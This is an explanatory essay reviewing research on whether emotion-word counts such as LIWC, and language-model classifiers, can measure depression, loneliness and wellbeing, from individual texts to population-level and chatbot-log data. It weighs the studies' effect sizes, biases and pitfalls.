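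The audience may matter as well, but it is hard to separate from the request. In all the studies with a clear correlation, people were writing or talking for researchers, while in the others they were addressing friends or followers. In a 2010 experiment described by Tov and colleagues, Rodriguez, Holleran and Mehl varied only the audience, asking people to describe themselves either as if in a private diary or as if on a public blog. Sadness words correlated substantially with depressive symptoms in the diary version but not in the blog. That would make sense if people hide sadness from strangers, but the experiment had only 57 participants.

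Small samples explain some of the remaining disagreement between studies. Sun and colleagues list seven earlier studies that compared negative emotion words with depressive symptoms. Four of them, including a meta-analysis of more than 4,000 people, found that people with more symptoms used more of these words. The other three had 22, 57 and 96 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.2. Six of the listed studies compared positive emotion words with depressive symptoms, and only two found that people with more symptoms used fewer of them.

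Misread words also weaken the link between emotion word counts and feelings. In a 2011 study that Sun and colleagues cite, Cohen removed words with common non-emotional meanings, such as *pretty* and *like*, from LIWC's emotion lists. The shortened lists were more strongly associated with distress and depression than the originals. Editing a lexicon may therefore help, but not when people don't mention their feelings.

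The direction of a relation can depend on the setting. The American students talked more when they were happy, while the Belgian participants typed more when they were angry or stressed and less when they were happy. Mehl, Robbins and Holleran (2013), in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic*, analyzed the language of 90 people in two kinds of communication and similarly found that the link between word use and personality could change from one context to the other. A correlation found in diaries or tweets therefore can't replace a test on the kind of text a researcher wants to score.

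In *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, Munin, Ong and colleagues tested five lexicons, including LIWC-22, VADER and ANEW, on three data sets with between 193 and 1,856 people each. Average text length ranged from about 317 to 2,783 words across the data sets. Language was related to observers' ratings of emotion in all three data sets, but to people's own reports in only two. This fits the distinction between expressed and felt emotion, since observers can judge only from what a person expresses.

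### Do words and questionnaires measure different things?

LIWC's makers argue that self-reports and language may both be valid yet capture different things, so a weak correlation between them doesn't show that either has failed. Two of them, Boyd and Pennebaker, write in *Language-based Personality* (2017) that questionnaires reflect only "people's explicit theories of what they think they are like". A man may sincerely believe that he is easygoing while his colleagues, and perhaps his emails, give a different impression.

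Questionnaires, bodily signs such as heart rate, and behavior generally agree only weakly when researchers use them to measure the same emotion. Sun and colleagues, whose results were unfavorable to LIWC, allow that it might pick up a part of emotion that people express in words without being aware of it.

The argument that word counts can be more accurate than self-reports works better for personality than for mood. People can easily misjudge how generous or easygoing they are, because that depends on how they compare with others. It is harder to be wrong about whether one feels miserable right now. People can lie about it or fail to find the right word, but it is not obvious why a word count would be more accurate.

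A low correlation could also mean that word counts measure emotion poorly, because they misread words or because the messages are short or about unemotional topics such as spreadsheets. Researchers need a third measure to tell the two explanations apart. If language captures a real part of emotion that questionnaires miss, word counts should agree with that third measure or predict something the questionnaires don't, such as which users later seek treatment.

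Studies have also used observers' ratings as a third measure, with mixed results. In the American recordings, the students' own reports agreed with the observers far better than LIWC did. LIWC's negative emotion words correlated with observed negative emotion at 0.07 and its anger words at 0.09, and neither correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. Munin and colleagues' results are more favorable to the reply, since emotion words were related to observers' ratings in all three of their data sets. But this suggests that the "different thing" is expressed emotion, which nobody doubted words could convey, rather than some hidden part of what the writer feels.

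Word counts are attractive to a company with millions of conversations and few questionnaires because they could replace asking people how they feel. They can't do that if words and self-reports measure different things. In that case, LIWC's introduction for users would also need rewriting, since it states that people who use many happy words are probably feeling happy. A score that measures something other than people's own satisfaction and feelings, even validly, should not be called a measure of wellbeing.

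Vine and colleagues, who include Boyd and Pennebaker, two of LIWC's developers, write that their approach is best suited to patterns across a whole sample, and that readers should treat inferences about any one person or small group "with skepticism". Their reason is that words correspond only imperfectly to what is on a person's mind. They were discussing the variety of emotion words, but the same reason applies equally to ordinary counts.

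However, a score can be useful even if it doesn't measure feelings. Sun and colleagues accept that LIWC's emotion scores may predict outcomes that matter, even though the scores did not track what their students felt. A chatbot company could test this by checking whether users with high negative-emotion scores are more likely to ask for a crisis line in the following month. If they are, the company could use the score to choose which users to ask about their wellbeing, without claiming that the score shows how they feel.

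## Pronouns and absolute words as signs of depression

Depression may also show in words that don't name a feeling. People with depressive symptoms tend to say *I*, *me* and *my* slightly more often than other people, and they may use more absolutist words, such as *always*, *never* and *completely*. LIWC has a category for first-person singular pronouns, and researchers can load their own list of absolutist words into the program.

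*I* is much more common than sadness words, so a precise score requires far less text. Sarcasm also causes fewer errors with pronouns than with emotion words, because the *I* in "I just love being ignored" still refers to the writer.

### Self-focus and all-or-nothing thinking

The usual explanation for the pronouns is a theory Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg published in 1987, which Tølbøll (2019) summarizes in *Linguistic features in depression*. Someone who loses an important source of self-esteem, such as a partner, turns her attention inward to deal with the loss. If she can't turn it outward again, she sets standards she can't meet and feels worse when she falls short. Someone who thinks about herself much of the day will probably also talk about herself more, which in English usually requires the word *I*.

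The explanation for the link between absolutist words and depression comes from cognitive therapy, which treats all-or-nothing thinking as one of the distortions behind depression and anxiety. For example, someone who writes "I always ruin everything" is overlooking the days when nothing went wrong.

*In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) argues that both kinds of word make good markers because people don't ordinarily make a conscious choice of function words, the pronouns, articles and other small words that structure a sentence. A user who wants to seem cheerful can type *fine* instead of *miserable*, but is unlikely to track how often they type *I*. This is plausible, but Tølbøll's results give it little support. She reasoned that people have more chance to censor themselves in writing than in speech, yet the type of task made no detectable difference to the link with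 depression for either pronouns or emotion words.

### How strong the link with "I" is

*A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations between depression and first-person singular pronouns, from 3,758 people. The overall correlation was 0.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.16. The analysis included many unpublished results, which matters because researchers who find no correlation may never publish that result. The correlation was similar in published and unpublished results, and in men and women.

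A larger preregistered study, Tackman and colleagues' *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019), found an even weaker link. It pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the United States and Germany. The correlation was 0.10, so pronouns accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in depression. A person in the half that says *I* more often has a 53 percent chance of being in the more depressed half.

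Tølbøll's meta-analysis gives higher estimates. Pronoun use had a correlation of 0.19 with the severity of depression, and depressed people scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than healthy people on pronoun use. A randomly chosen depressed person would therefore use more of these pronouns than a randomly chosen healthy person about 62 percent of the time. But the 22 pronoun studies she combined had only 1,842 participants, and some compared diagnosed patients with healthy people, leaving out everyone in between. The lower estimates are probably a better guide to a chatbot's ordinary users.

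### Depression or distress in general

Tackman and colleagues also tested whether the link is specific to depression. They measured negative emotionality, a tendency to become sad, worried or angry easily, and found that it was similarly related to pronoun use. Among people with equal negative emotionality, those who were more depressed used only slightly more first-person pronouns, but among people who were equally depressed, those with more negative emotionality still used more.

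The pronouns are therefore better understood as a sign of proneness to distress than of depression. In *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* (Blue, 2018), Matthias Mehl, one of the researchers, said that anyone using such a tool for screening needs to know whether it detects a risk of depression or a broader tendency to feel bad. A company that wants to offer general support could use a tool that detects the broader tendency, but it shouldn't report the result as a rate of depression.

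The link between pronouns and depression also depends on what people are talking about. Tackman and colleagues found it when people discussed something personal, such as a recent breakup, but not in impersonal tasks such as describing a picture. In *Me, myself, and I* (Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015), people with more severe symptoms in some groups used more pronouns when recalling negative memories, but not when recalling positive ones. Among patients with major depression, pronoun use was unrelated to symptom severity even for negative memories, with a correlation of −0.03.

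The conversation itself may account for part of the difference in pronoun use between depressed and healthy people. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) compared transcripts of primary care visits by patients with and without depression. The depressed patients used more first-person singular pronouns, but so did their clinicians. Since the clinicians presumably weren't depressed, a conversation about someone's mood may invite more sentences that begin with "I feel" or "I think".

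### *Always*, *never* and *completely*

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone tested absolutist words on posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. They began with over 300 candidate words, kept the 22 most common, and asked two clinical psychologists and three linguists to judge them, which left 19. They also subtracted common false matches, such as "not completely", "almost completely" and "hello everyone".

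| Forums | Absolutist words (% of all words) |
|---|---|
| General, asthma, diabetes and cancer | 0.97 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 1.13 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.14 |
| Recovery from depression or suicidal thoughts | 1.31 |
| Depression | 1.45 |
| Anxiety | 1.45 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.80 |

The cancer forums are a useful comparison because their members have good reason to be distressed, but they used no more absolutist words than people on general forums. Absolutist words were more common on the suicide forums than on the depression forums, but negative emotion words were not, so counting only negative emotion words would not have shown this difference.

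Absolutist words are far less useful for judging individuals than the published effect sizes suggest. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report a difference of 3.14 standard deviations between the depression and control forums, but this seems to describe whole forums, whose averages vary much less than individuals do. The averages and standard deviations they give for members imply a difference of only about 0.5. At that size, a random member of a depression forum would use more absolutist words than a random control member roughly 64 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent if the difference between individuals were 3.14. Longer samples might separate people better, since depression forum members contributed an average of only about 340 words each, five of them absolutist.

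The researchers also had no diagnoses or questionnaire answers, only the name of the forum where each person posted. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, addressed this by interviewing 144 German speakers, of whom a third had clinical depression, a third had milder symptoms and a third had never been depressed. Three times a day for two weeks, the participants recorded how they felt and how they were coping. Absolutist words made up 2.12 percent of the clinically depressed group's speech and 1.60 percent of the never-depressed group's, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. This is close to the difference between forum members, which makes the finding more credible.

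The results were less encouraging for tracking one person over time. When a recording was negative, people who used more absolutist words than usual reported *less* depressed mood at that moment. Bauer and colleagues found higher depressed mood 12 to 24 hours later, and suggest that sweeping statements may bring short-term relief but worsen mood in the longer term. Both effects were tiny: an extra percentage point of absolutist words went with a drop in depressed mood of about 0.04 points on an 11-point scale, and later with a rise of about 0.02 points. A company that tracked increases in a user's use of *always* and *never* would learn almost nothing about her mood that day.

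Translation adds another problem. The most common word on the German list was *ganz*, which can mean "whole" but also "quite". Someone who says she feels "ganz gut" may mean only that she is fairly well.

Absolutist words can also remain common after the depression has lifted. Members of the recovery forums used more of them than the control groups did, although their posts were the most positive in the study. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone think absolutist thinking may make people vulnerable to another episode. The words could therefore interest a clinician, but a measure of current wellbeing that counts them would give a recovered user too low a score.

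### A marker that depends on race

Edwards and Holtzman concluded that first-person pronouns appear "to be useful across demographic lines". In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds across race. They recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, with the two groups matched on age and gender. Each participant shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, which has one more item than the PHQ-8.

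White participants with more severe depression used more first-person singular pronouns. Black participants used more of these pronouns overall, but their use did not vary with depression. The use of five groups of words about negative feelings, including self-criticism and worthlessness, also varied with depression only in White participants.

The researchers then trained models to predict depression from a much wider range of words and phrases. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression.

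| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained only on Black participants' posts did no better for Black participants. The gap therefore can't be due only to developers training their models mostly on White people's text, which is a common explanation for such gaps.

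Using the same cutoff for all users would cause two problems. Suppose first-person pronouns average 6 percent of words for White users and 7 percent for Black users, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. If a company flags everyone above 8 percent, it will flag about 16 percent of White users and 31 percent of Black users, even if depression is equally common in both groups. If the pattern on Facebook holds, the Black users it flags will also be no more likely to be depressed than the Black users it doesn't flag. Comparing each user with their own group's average would equalize the share of users flagged in each group, but it would not make the flags informative for Black users, and the company would need to know each user's race.

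The use of Facebook posts may partly explain the missing link between Black users' language and depression. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that status updates are public, and that Black users who face prejudice may save talk of mental illness for more private settings. He mentions chatbots as a place where people might disclose more. Chatbot logs could therefore show a link that Facebook posts do not, but a company would have to check this before relying on the score.

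### Loneliness in older adults' speech

In *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech*, Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues (2026) looked for similar markers in 1,465 telephone interviews with 310 residents of American senior housing. Staff from the residents' own housing asked them about topics such as their day or a favorite memory, then gave them a three-question loneliness scale.

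| LIWC-22 category | Correlation with loneliness |
|---|---|
| Tentative words (such as *maybe*) | 0.15 |
| First-person singular pronouns | 0.14 |
| Negative tone | 0.12 |
| Negative emotion | 0.11 |
| All-or-none words (such as *always*) | −0.07 |
| First-person plural pronouns (such as *we*) | −0.11 |
| References to other people | −0.18 |

Pronouns were about as strongly related to loneliness as negative words were, but each accounted for only around 2 percent of the variation in it. The interviews averaged about 1,300 words, so too little text is not an obvious explanation. A model that used all the LIWC categories together reached a correlation of 0.27, and adding other language measures and voice features raised this only to 0.30.

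Contrary to the theory, lonelier people used slightly fewer all-or-none words and more tentative words. This doesn't refute Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's finding, because loneliness is not depression and LIWC's category differs from their list. But it suggests that a company shouldn't treat *always* and *never* as signs of distress in general.

The correlations are also less certain than they look because Khandode and colleagues counted each interview separately. The average resident gave nearly five interviews, and one person's interviews are likely to resemble each other.

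Pronoun use correlated with loneliness at 0.18 among White participants, but no LIWC category rose significantly with loneliness among Black participants. This resembles the Facebook result and counts somewhat against De Freitas's explanation, since the calls weren't public. But residents may not have wanted to confide in housing staff, and only 70 residents were Black. Unlike Rai and colleagues, the researchers also didn't test whether the correlations differed between the two groups.

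### "I need a cover letter"

A user who types "I need a cover letter" scores 20 percent on first-person singular pronouns, but she scores zero if she types "Write a cover letter". The difference probably reflects her habits of phrasing more than mood. "Can you help me with my cover letter?" scores 25 percent. Half of that comes from *my*, which LIWC includes in the category although Tackman and colleagues found no link between possessive pronouns and depression.

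People also use absolutist words in ordinary requests. In "Make sure the function always returns a number and never an empty string", two of the 13 words are absolutist ("always" and "never"). That is 15 percent, more than ten times the average on the depression forums, though the user is only being precise about code.

Scores also depend on who uses the chatbot. *The Story of 'I' Tracking* (Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that younger people, women and people of lower status tend to use *I* more. If an app attracts more teenagers, its average use of *I* could rise without any change in how its users feel.

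The type of conversation probably affects pronoun rates most. In nearly three-quarters of the typed counseling sessions studied in *Predicting Mental Health Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities*, first-person singular pronouns made up between 6.9 and 13.8 percent of the words. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that they made up about 3 percent, and that the rate was only half a percentage point higher among users with at least moderate depressive symptoms. A user who stops asking about spreadsheets and starts talking about her divorce could therefore raise her rate by far more than that, whether or not she is depressed.

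## Measuring a whole population by its words

Word counts can track the mood of a whole population over time, although they are a poor measure of any one person's mood. In Britain, the share of tweets containing a sadness word rose and fell roughly in step with the share of people who reported feeling sad in a weekly survey. Word counts work less well for comparing places. In American counties where people used more of LIWC's positive words, residents tended to be less satisfied with their lives. Both findings come from more than a billion tweets, so a shortage of text can't explain the difference.

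### Which errors cancel out

Averaging over many users reduces random error, just as collecting more text from one user does. If the errors are independent, the standard error for the average of 10,000 users is a hundredth of that for one user.

Averaging over more users doesn't remove errors that push everyone's score in the same direction. If a lexicon counts *lol* as positive and all users start typing it more often, the average rises by the same amount whether the company has ten users or ten million.

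Shared errors are especially troublesome when words and feelings are only weakly related. Suppose word scores correlate with mood at 0.2 and average mood drops by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average score then falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. With a million users a week, the standard error of the difference between two weeks is about 0.0014, so a company would easily detect the drop. But it would just as easily detect a 0.02 drop caused by a new slang word, and it couldn't tell from the scores which had happened.

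A shared error does no harm, however, if it is equally large in everything a researcher compares.

### Comparing American counties

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, tested lexicons and machine-learning methods on 1.53 billion geotagged English tweets from 2009 to 2015. They calculated scores for 1,208 US counties and compared them with answers from 1.73 million Gallup telephone interviews, which asked about life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness. Each county had at least 300 respondents.

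The lexicons included LIWC2015, ANEW, LabMT, which rates about 10,000 common words from sad to happy, and the PERMA lexicon, which has 402 less ambiguous words. The machine-learning methods, which the researchers call data-driven, used examples to find which words go with high or low wellbeing. Some were trained on sentences that people had labelled, one on Facebook users' own life satisfaction, and the rest directly on the county surveys.

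| Method | Life satisfaction | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive emotion | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| LIWC positive emotion without *lol*, *love* and *good* | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| LIWC negative emotion | −0.32 | −0.27 | 0.22 |
| LabMT | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| LabMT without 15 words | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| ANEW | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| PERMA positive emotion | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.19 |
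| Data-driven, from labelled sentences (positive) | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| Data-driven, from individuals' life satisfaction | 0.39 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| Data-driven, from the county surveys | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

LIWC's positive list and LabMT had correlations with the wrong sign for all three survey answers. Jaidka and colleagues put ANEW in the same group, but its correlations are so close to zero that "uninformative" is a fairer description. LIWC's negative list had the right sign for all three. The models in the last row did best, partly because the researchers trained a separate model for each survey answer, which made the task easier. The separate training is also why a positive correlation with sadness is correct in that row.

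Three words, *lol*, *love* and *good*, made up about a quarter of the matches on LIWC's positive list, and all three were more common in less happy counties. Removing them changed the list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, though its correlation with life satisfaction stayed slightly negative. The researchers chose the words after seeing how they correlated with the surveys, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new data.

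The underlying problem was income. People in poorer counties reported lower life satisfaction but used more of the misleading positive words, especially in the South and Southeast. LIWC's positive score correlated at −0.40 with an index of income and education. When the researchers controlled for income and education, most correlations between language and wellbeing shrank considerably. Adjusting for age, gender and race, or comparing counties only with others in the same state, made little difference.

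Jaidka and colleagues also split the positive list by topic. Positive words about work, such as *success* and *award*, were more common in satisfied counties (a correlation of 0.33). Positive words about social life, such as *love* and *trust*, were more common in dissatisfied ones (−0.32), and so, to a lesser extent, were religious words such as *bless* (−0.11). Many studies of individuals have linked religion and love to greater happiness, and the county figures may only show that people in poorer places write about these things more, not that either makes people unhappy.

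Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same questions as Gallup's respondents, LIWC's positive score had almost no correlation with life satisfaction (0.04), whereas the correlation between counties was negative. Averaging by county had removed much of the random error, leaving mostly a difference in how people in richer and poorer places write.

Word counts predicted county wellbeing nearly as well as the best method when the researchers let a model learn how much weight to give each of 73 LIWC categories. Models of this kind can learn that *taxes* and *mortgage*, which sound unpleasant, are signs of a prosperous county. That helps them compare counties but could make them misleading over time. If people start writing about mortgages because they can't pay them, a model that treats *mortgage* as a sign of prosperity will raise their wellbeing score.

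### Britain, week by week

*Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19* (Metzler, Pellert and Garcia, 2022), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, describes two studies that compare a population with itself at different times. The first, *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021), compared 1.5 billion tweets from British users over two years with a weekly YouGov survey. The survey asked roughly 2,000 people, selected to represent the British population, which emotions they had felt.

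The researchers used slightly adapted LIWC lists and counted the share of tweets with at least one matching word. They also used a RoBERTa neural network classifier that they had trained on tweets with emotion labels. In October 2020 they publicly registered their predictions for the LIWC scores, so the later period is a genuine test of the lexicon.

| Survey answer | Method | Correlation to October 2020 | Correlation from November 2020 |
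|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | LIWC sadness (lexicon) | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | RoBERTa sadness | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | LIWC anxiety (lexicon) | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | RoBERTa fear | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | LIWC positive emotion (lexicon) | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | RoBERTa joy | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The sadness list did as well here as the neural network, though it did not track sadness in the Singapore diaries, probably in part because the diaries were very short. The British sample contains almost 15 million tweets a week. In spring 2019 about 6 percent of British tweets had a sadness word, which would be nearly 900,000 a week.

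The correlations for fear were much higher in the first period, which includes the start of the pandemic. Fear rose sharply in both the tweets and the survey answers in spring 2020, and one large shared rise can produce a high correlation even if the smaller movements match poorly. A company that tested its word counts only during a crisis would therefore overestimate their accuracy in an ordinary month.

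LIWC's list of positive words failed again. Metzler and colleagues suggest that the list is too broad, with words such as *handsome*, *yummy* and *bonus*, and that people may use positive words to reassure each other in bad times.

People who tweet are not typical of the British public, so the good results for sadness need an explanation. Garcia and colleagues suggest that users also write about the feelings of people around them. They found *he*, *she*, *they* or a similar pronoun in 27 percent of tweets with a sadness word and in 17 percent of other tweets. Some of that gap may arise because longer tweets have more room for both kinds of word. If the explanation is right, a sentence like "my mum is so sad" adds useful information to a score for the country, even though it causes an error in a score for its writer. A chatbot company wants to measure only its users, so the sentence would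 cause an error in its score for the whole user population as well.

The researchers also counted explicit statements such as "I am sad" for 12 emotions. These counts tracked the survey fairly well for feeling scared (0.75), frustrated (0.61) and stressed (0.56), but not for feeling lonely (−0.12). Rarity alone doesn't explain the result for loneliness, because the 183 tweets a week about being lonely were about as many as those about being frustrated. Lonely people may not say so on Twitter. They might be more willing to tell a companion app, but nothing in the British data suggests that the number who do would track the number who are lonely.

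### Austria, day by day

For 20 days in November 2020, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* asked its online readers whether they had a good or bad feeling about the previous day. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) compared the 268,128 answers with posts in the newspaper's forum and with Austrian tweets. The main score averaged the results of a lexicon, the German version of LIWC, and a neural network, German Sentiment. In the forum, this score correlated at 0.93 with the daily share of good answers.

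| Method | Forum, same day | Twitter, same day | Twitter, one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC, positive minus negative | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| LIWC positive | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| LIWC negative | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| German Sentiment, positive minus negative | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

These figures are probably too high. The researchers averaged the text scores over three-day windows, and 20 days contain only about seven windows that don't overlap. On Twitter, the analysis they had registered in advance gave a correlation of 0.63 for the combined score. It rose to 0.71 when they included accounts with more followers and to 0.90 when they also shifted the tweets by a day. They noticed this delay only after looking at the data, although it is plausible that news takes a day to spread to Twitter.

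LIWC's negative lists worked in Britain but its positive list did not, and the Austrian forum showed the reverse. Pellert and colleagues think the negative list may have missed Austrian dialect words common in the forum. They had also removed *love*, *good*, *LOL* and a few other words from the positive list beforehand, because earlier research had linked them to lower wellbeing. A chatbot company could not have guessed which list would work, since the researchers themselves learned it only because they had a survey.

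### Why comparing weeks can work when comparing places fails

Suppose a town's positive word score equals a baseline set by local speech habits plus 0.2 percentage points for each point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In a wealthy town, the baseline is 4.0 percent and satisfaction is 7.5, so the score is 5.5 percent. In a poorer town, where people type *lol* and *love* more, the baseline is 4.6 percent and satisfaction is 7.0, so the score is 6.0 percent and the town looks happier than the wealthy one even though its people are less satisfied.

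If satisfaction in the wealthy town then falls to 6.5, its score drops to 5.3 percent. The score moves in the right direction because the residents' habit of speech is the same in both months and cancels out.

The British data support this reasoning. Metzler and colleagues compared LIWC's positive score minus its negative score with a weekly survey of life satisfaction, and found correlations of 0.38 in the first period and 0.56 in the second. In the study of American counties, the correlation for LIWC's positive list was −0.21. The comparison isn't perfect, since the pandemic shifted both British series and the American study had no comparable event.

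A population's habits of speech can also change, especially on a growing service. Facebook used to publish a daily "Gross National Happiness" score, which was the rate of positive words in status updates minus the rate of negative words. According to Laurel Papworth's blog post *Facebook*, which reproduces the company's explanation, both rates were falling because users and their ways of using status updates had become more varied. Facebook subtracted one rate from the other to correct for this, but that works only if both fall by the same amount.

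*Can well being be measured using Facebook status updates* compared this score with a life satisfaction questionnaire that an average of 34 users completed each day for a year. The correlation was negative and not statistically significant. The test was weak, because 34 answers a day, or 238 a week, can reliably detect only week-to-week changes of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. Still, the result shows that a plausible-looking graph is little evidence that a score measures happiness. This score rose on national holidays, which could happen without any change in happiness because people type "Happy Thanksgiving" even when they are miserable.

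### A chatbot's weekly average

Suppose 10 percent of the words that users type to a chatbot belong to support conversations, in which people discuss their problems, and 2 percent of the words in those conversations are negative. In all other conversations the rate is 0.3 percent. The weekly average is

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.47%

A few months later, support conversations make up 20 percent of use, and both rates are the same as before:

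0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.3% = 0.64%

Negative words have risen by more than a third although nobody feels worse. The company may have advertised the chatbot as a good listener, or users who once confided only in a friend may now also confide in the chatbot.

A changing mix of conversations can also hide rising distress. If users in support conversations start to feel worse and their rate rises to 2.4 percent, but a new spreadsheet feature reduces support to 7 percent of use, the overall average falls from 0.47 to 0.45 percent.

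A better classifier doesn't solve this problem. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) uses language models instead of word lists to classify 2.6 billion American tweets, and *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) uses an international version that covers about 10 billion. But even if a language model labelled every chatbot conversation correctly, the share of sad conversations would rise when support conversations doubled.

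### Breakdowns and surveys

The simplest check is to calculate the rate separately for each type of conversation, then recalculate the average using the original mix of 10 percent support and 90 percent everything else. In the first example this gives 0.47 percent in both periods, so the whole increase came from the change in mix. In the second it gives 0.51 percent, a deterioration that did not show in the ordinary average.

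Researchers had a similar dispute over books. Bollen and colleagues had reported a surge since the 1980s in phrases that mark distorted thinking. Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, attributed it to a growing share of fiction in the collection. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) replied in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*. They accepted that the phrases were about 43 percent more common in fiction, but estimated that the growth of fiction would raise the count by only 16 percent between 1980 and 2019, much less than the surge. The surge also hardly changed when they removed fiction. A chatbot company can run the same check by leaving out support conversations and recounting.

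Researchers should also separate new users from existing ones. If people who joined this month account for the whole rise in negative words, the service has attracted different people, and its existing users may be no worse off. Following the same users over time also helps, although it leaves out anyone who stopped using the chatbot, perhaps because they were unhappy.

It also helps to average each user's messages before averaging across users. Otherwise, one person who types 50,000 words counts as much as 500 people who type 100 each. Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues did this with nearly a billion tweets in *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2024), using lexicons with weights learned from data. They also gave more weight to groups that Twitter underrepresents, removed words whose use had shifted, and required at least 200 users per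 county each week. Their weekly national scores correlated with Gallup's survey at 0.67 for anxiety and worry, but only at 0.34 for depression and sadness.

Results can depend a good deal on who is writing. Garcia and colleagues gave men's and women's scores equal weight because men posted nearly two-thirds of the British tweets from users whose gender was known. Without this adjustment, the correlation between LIWC anxiety and feeling scared in the second period would have been 0.26 instead of 0.47.

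No breakdown can show why the mix changed. Users might open more support conversations because they feel worse, but describe their problems in the same words as before. The table adds this case to the two examples.

| What happened | Ordinary average | Average with the original mix | Survey of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support use doubled, nobody feels worse | 0.47% → 0.64% | 0.47% → 0.47% | No change |
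| Support users feel worse, support use fell | 0.47% → 0.45% | 0.47% → 0.51% | Support users report worse mood |
| Users feel worse and seek support more often | 0.47% → 0.64% | 0.47% → 0.47% | Users report worse mood |

The first and third cases have identical word counts, so only the survey can distinguish them. Holding the mix fixed would remove the only trace of distress in the third.

That survey should ask a random sample of all users, not just those in support conversations, the same question about their mood every week. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation between two weeks, the company needs about 1,570 answers in each week. If 5 percent of users respond, it has to invite about 31,000 a week, which is feasible for a service with millions of users. The people who respond may differ from those who don't, but a chatbot company, unlike a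 polling firm, has text from both groups and can check whether they use the chatbot in the same way.

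## What is different about text typed to a chatbot

A diary entry is usually in the writer's own words and about the writer's own life, but a message to a chatbot may be neither. People ask for code, paste in other people's letters, write scenes in which a character dies, and ask what to do about a brother's drinking. The log also contains the chatbot's replies. Word counts had only modest results in tests on diaries, tweets and Facebook posts, where these problems were mostly absent, and they may be less accurate on chatbot logs.

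### Requests, pasted text and dictation

Most messages to ChatGPT are not about feelings. In 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classified 49 percent of messages as "asking" for information or advice, 40 percent as "doing" a task such as drafting text, and 11 percent as "expressing". Task requests usually dilute emotion scores, and the amount of dilution changes with the mix of messages. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer ChatGPT fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025.

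A language model can filter out most task requests, but the result depends on how researchers define them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) counts a message as "expressing" only if the user shares views or feelings without seeking information or action. Under that definition, "I can't stop crying, what should I do?" is "asking", so a researcher who kept only "expressing" messages would discard it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used a broader category of "affective" conversations, which covers personal exchanges motivated by emotional needs, including requests for advice. That category would include the question about crying, but it might exclude "Write to my boss that I can't come in because I can't stop crying", since the user is asking for an email.

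Pasted text can raise or lower a score. A user who pastes in a eulogy for a colleague's father and asks for corrections will score high on sadness, while one who pastes a 3,000-word lease below a complaint about her loneliness will score close to zero. Drafts written for someone else cause the same error even if the user types every word, as when an office assistant writes a condolence letter on her manager's behalf.

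An app could record what its users paste, but public collections such as WildChat, which has about a million ChatGPT conversations, do not mark which text was pasted. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested whether language models can tell pasted text from the user's own words. Twenty models were given 300 texts to edit, each with a casual comment on the line below, such as "I barely slept last night". The models worked the comment into the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7 percent of cases. One model rewrote a technical question to begin "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified".

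The models were editing, so they might do better if asked only to pick out the user's own words. But the sentence they misplaced was the only one about how the user was doing, and a filter that made the same mistake would delete that sentence along with the pasted text.

Adding a blank line before the comment didn't help. Markers around the pasted text reduced errors in 19 of the 20 models, for example from 19 to 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. By September 2026, one version of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was marking pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues calculate that this rule would miss a third of their examples. No such rule helps if a user writes the whole message elsewhere and pastes it in.

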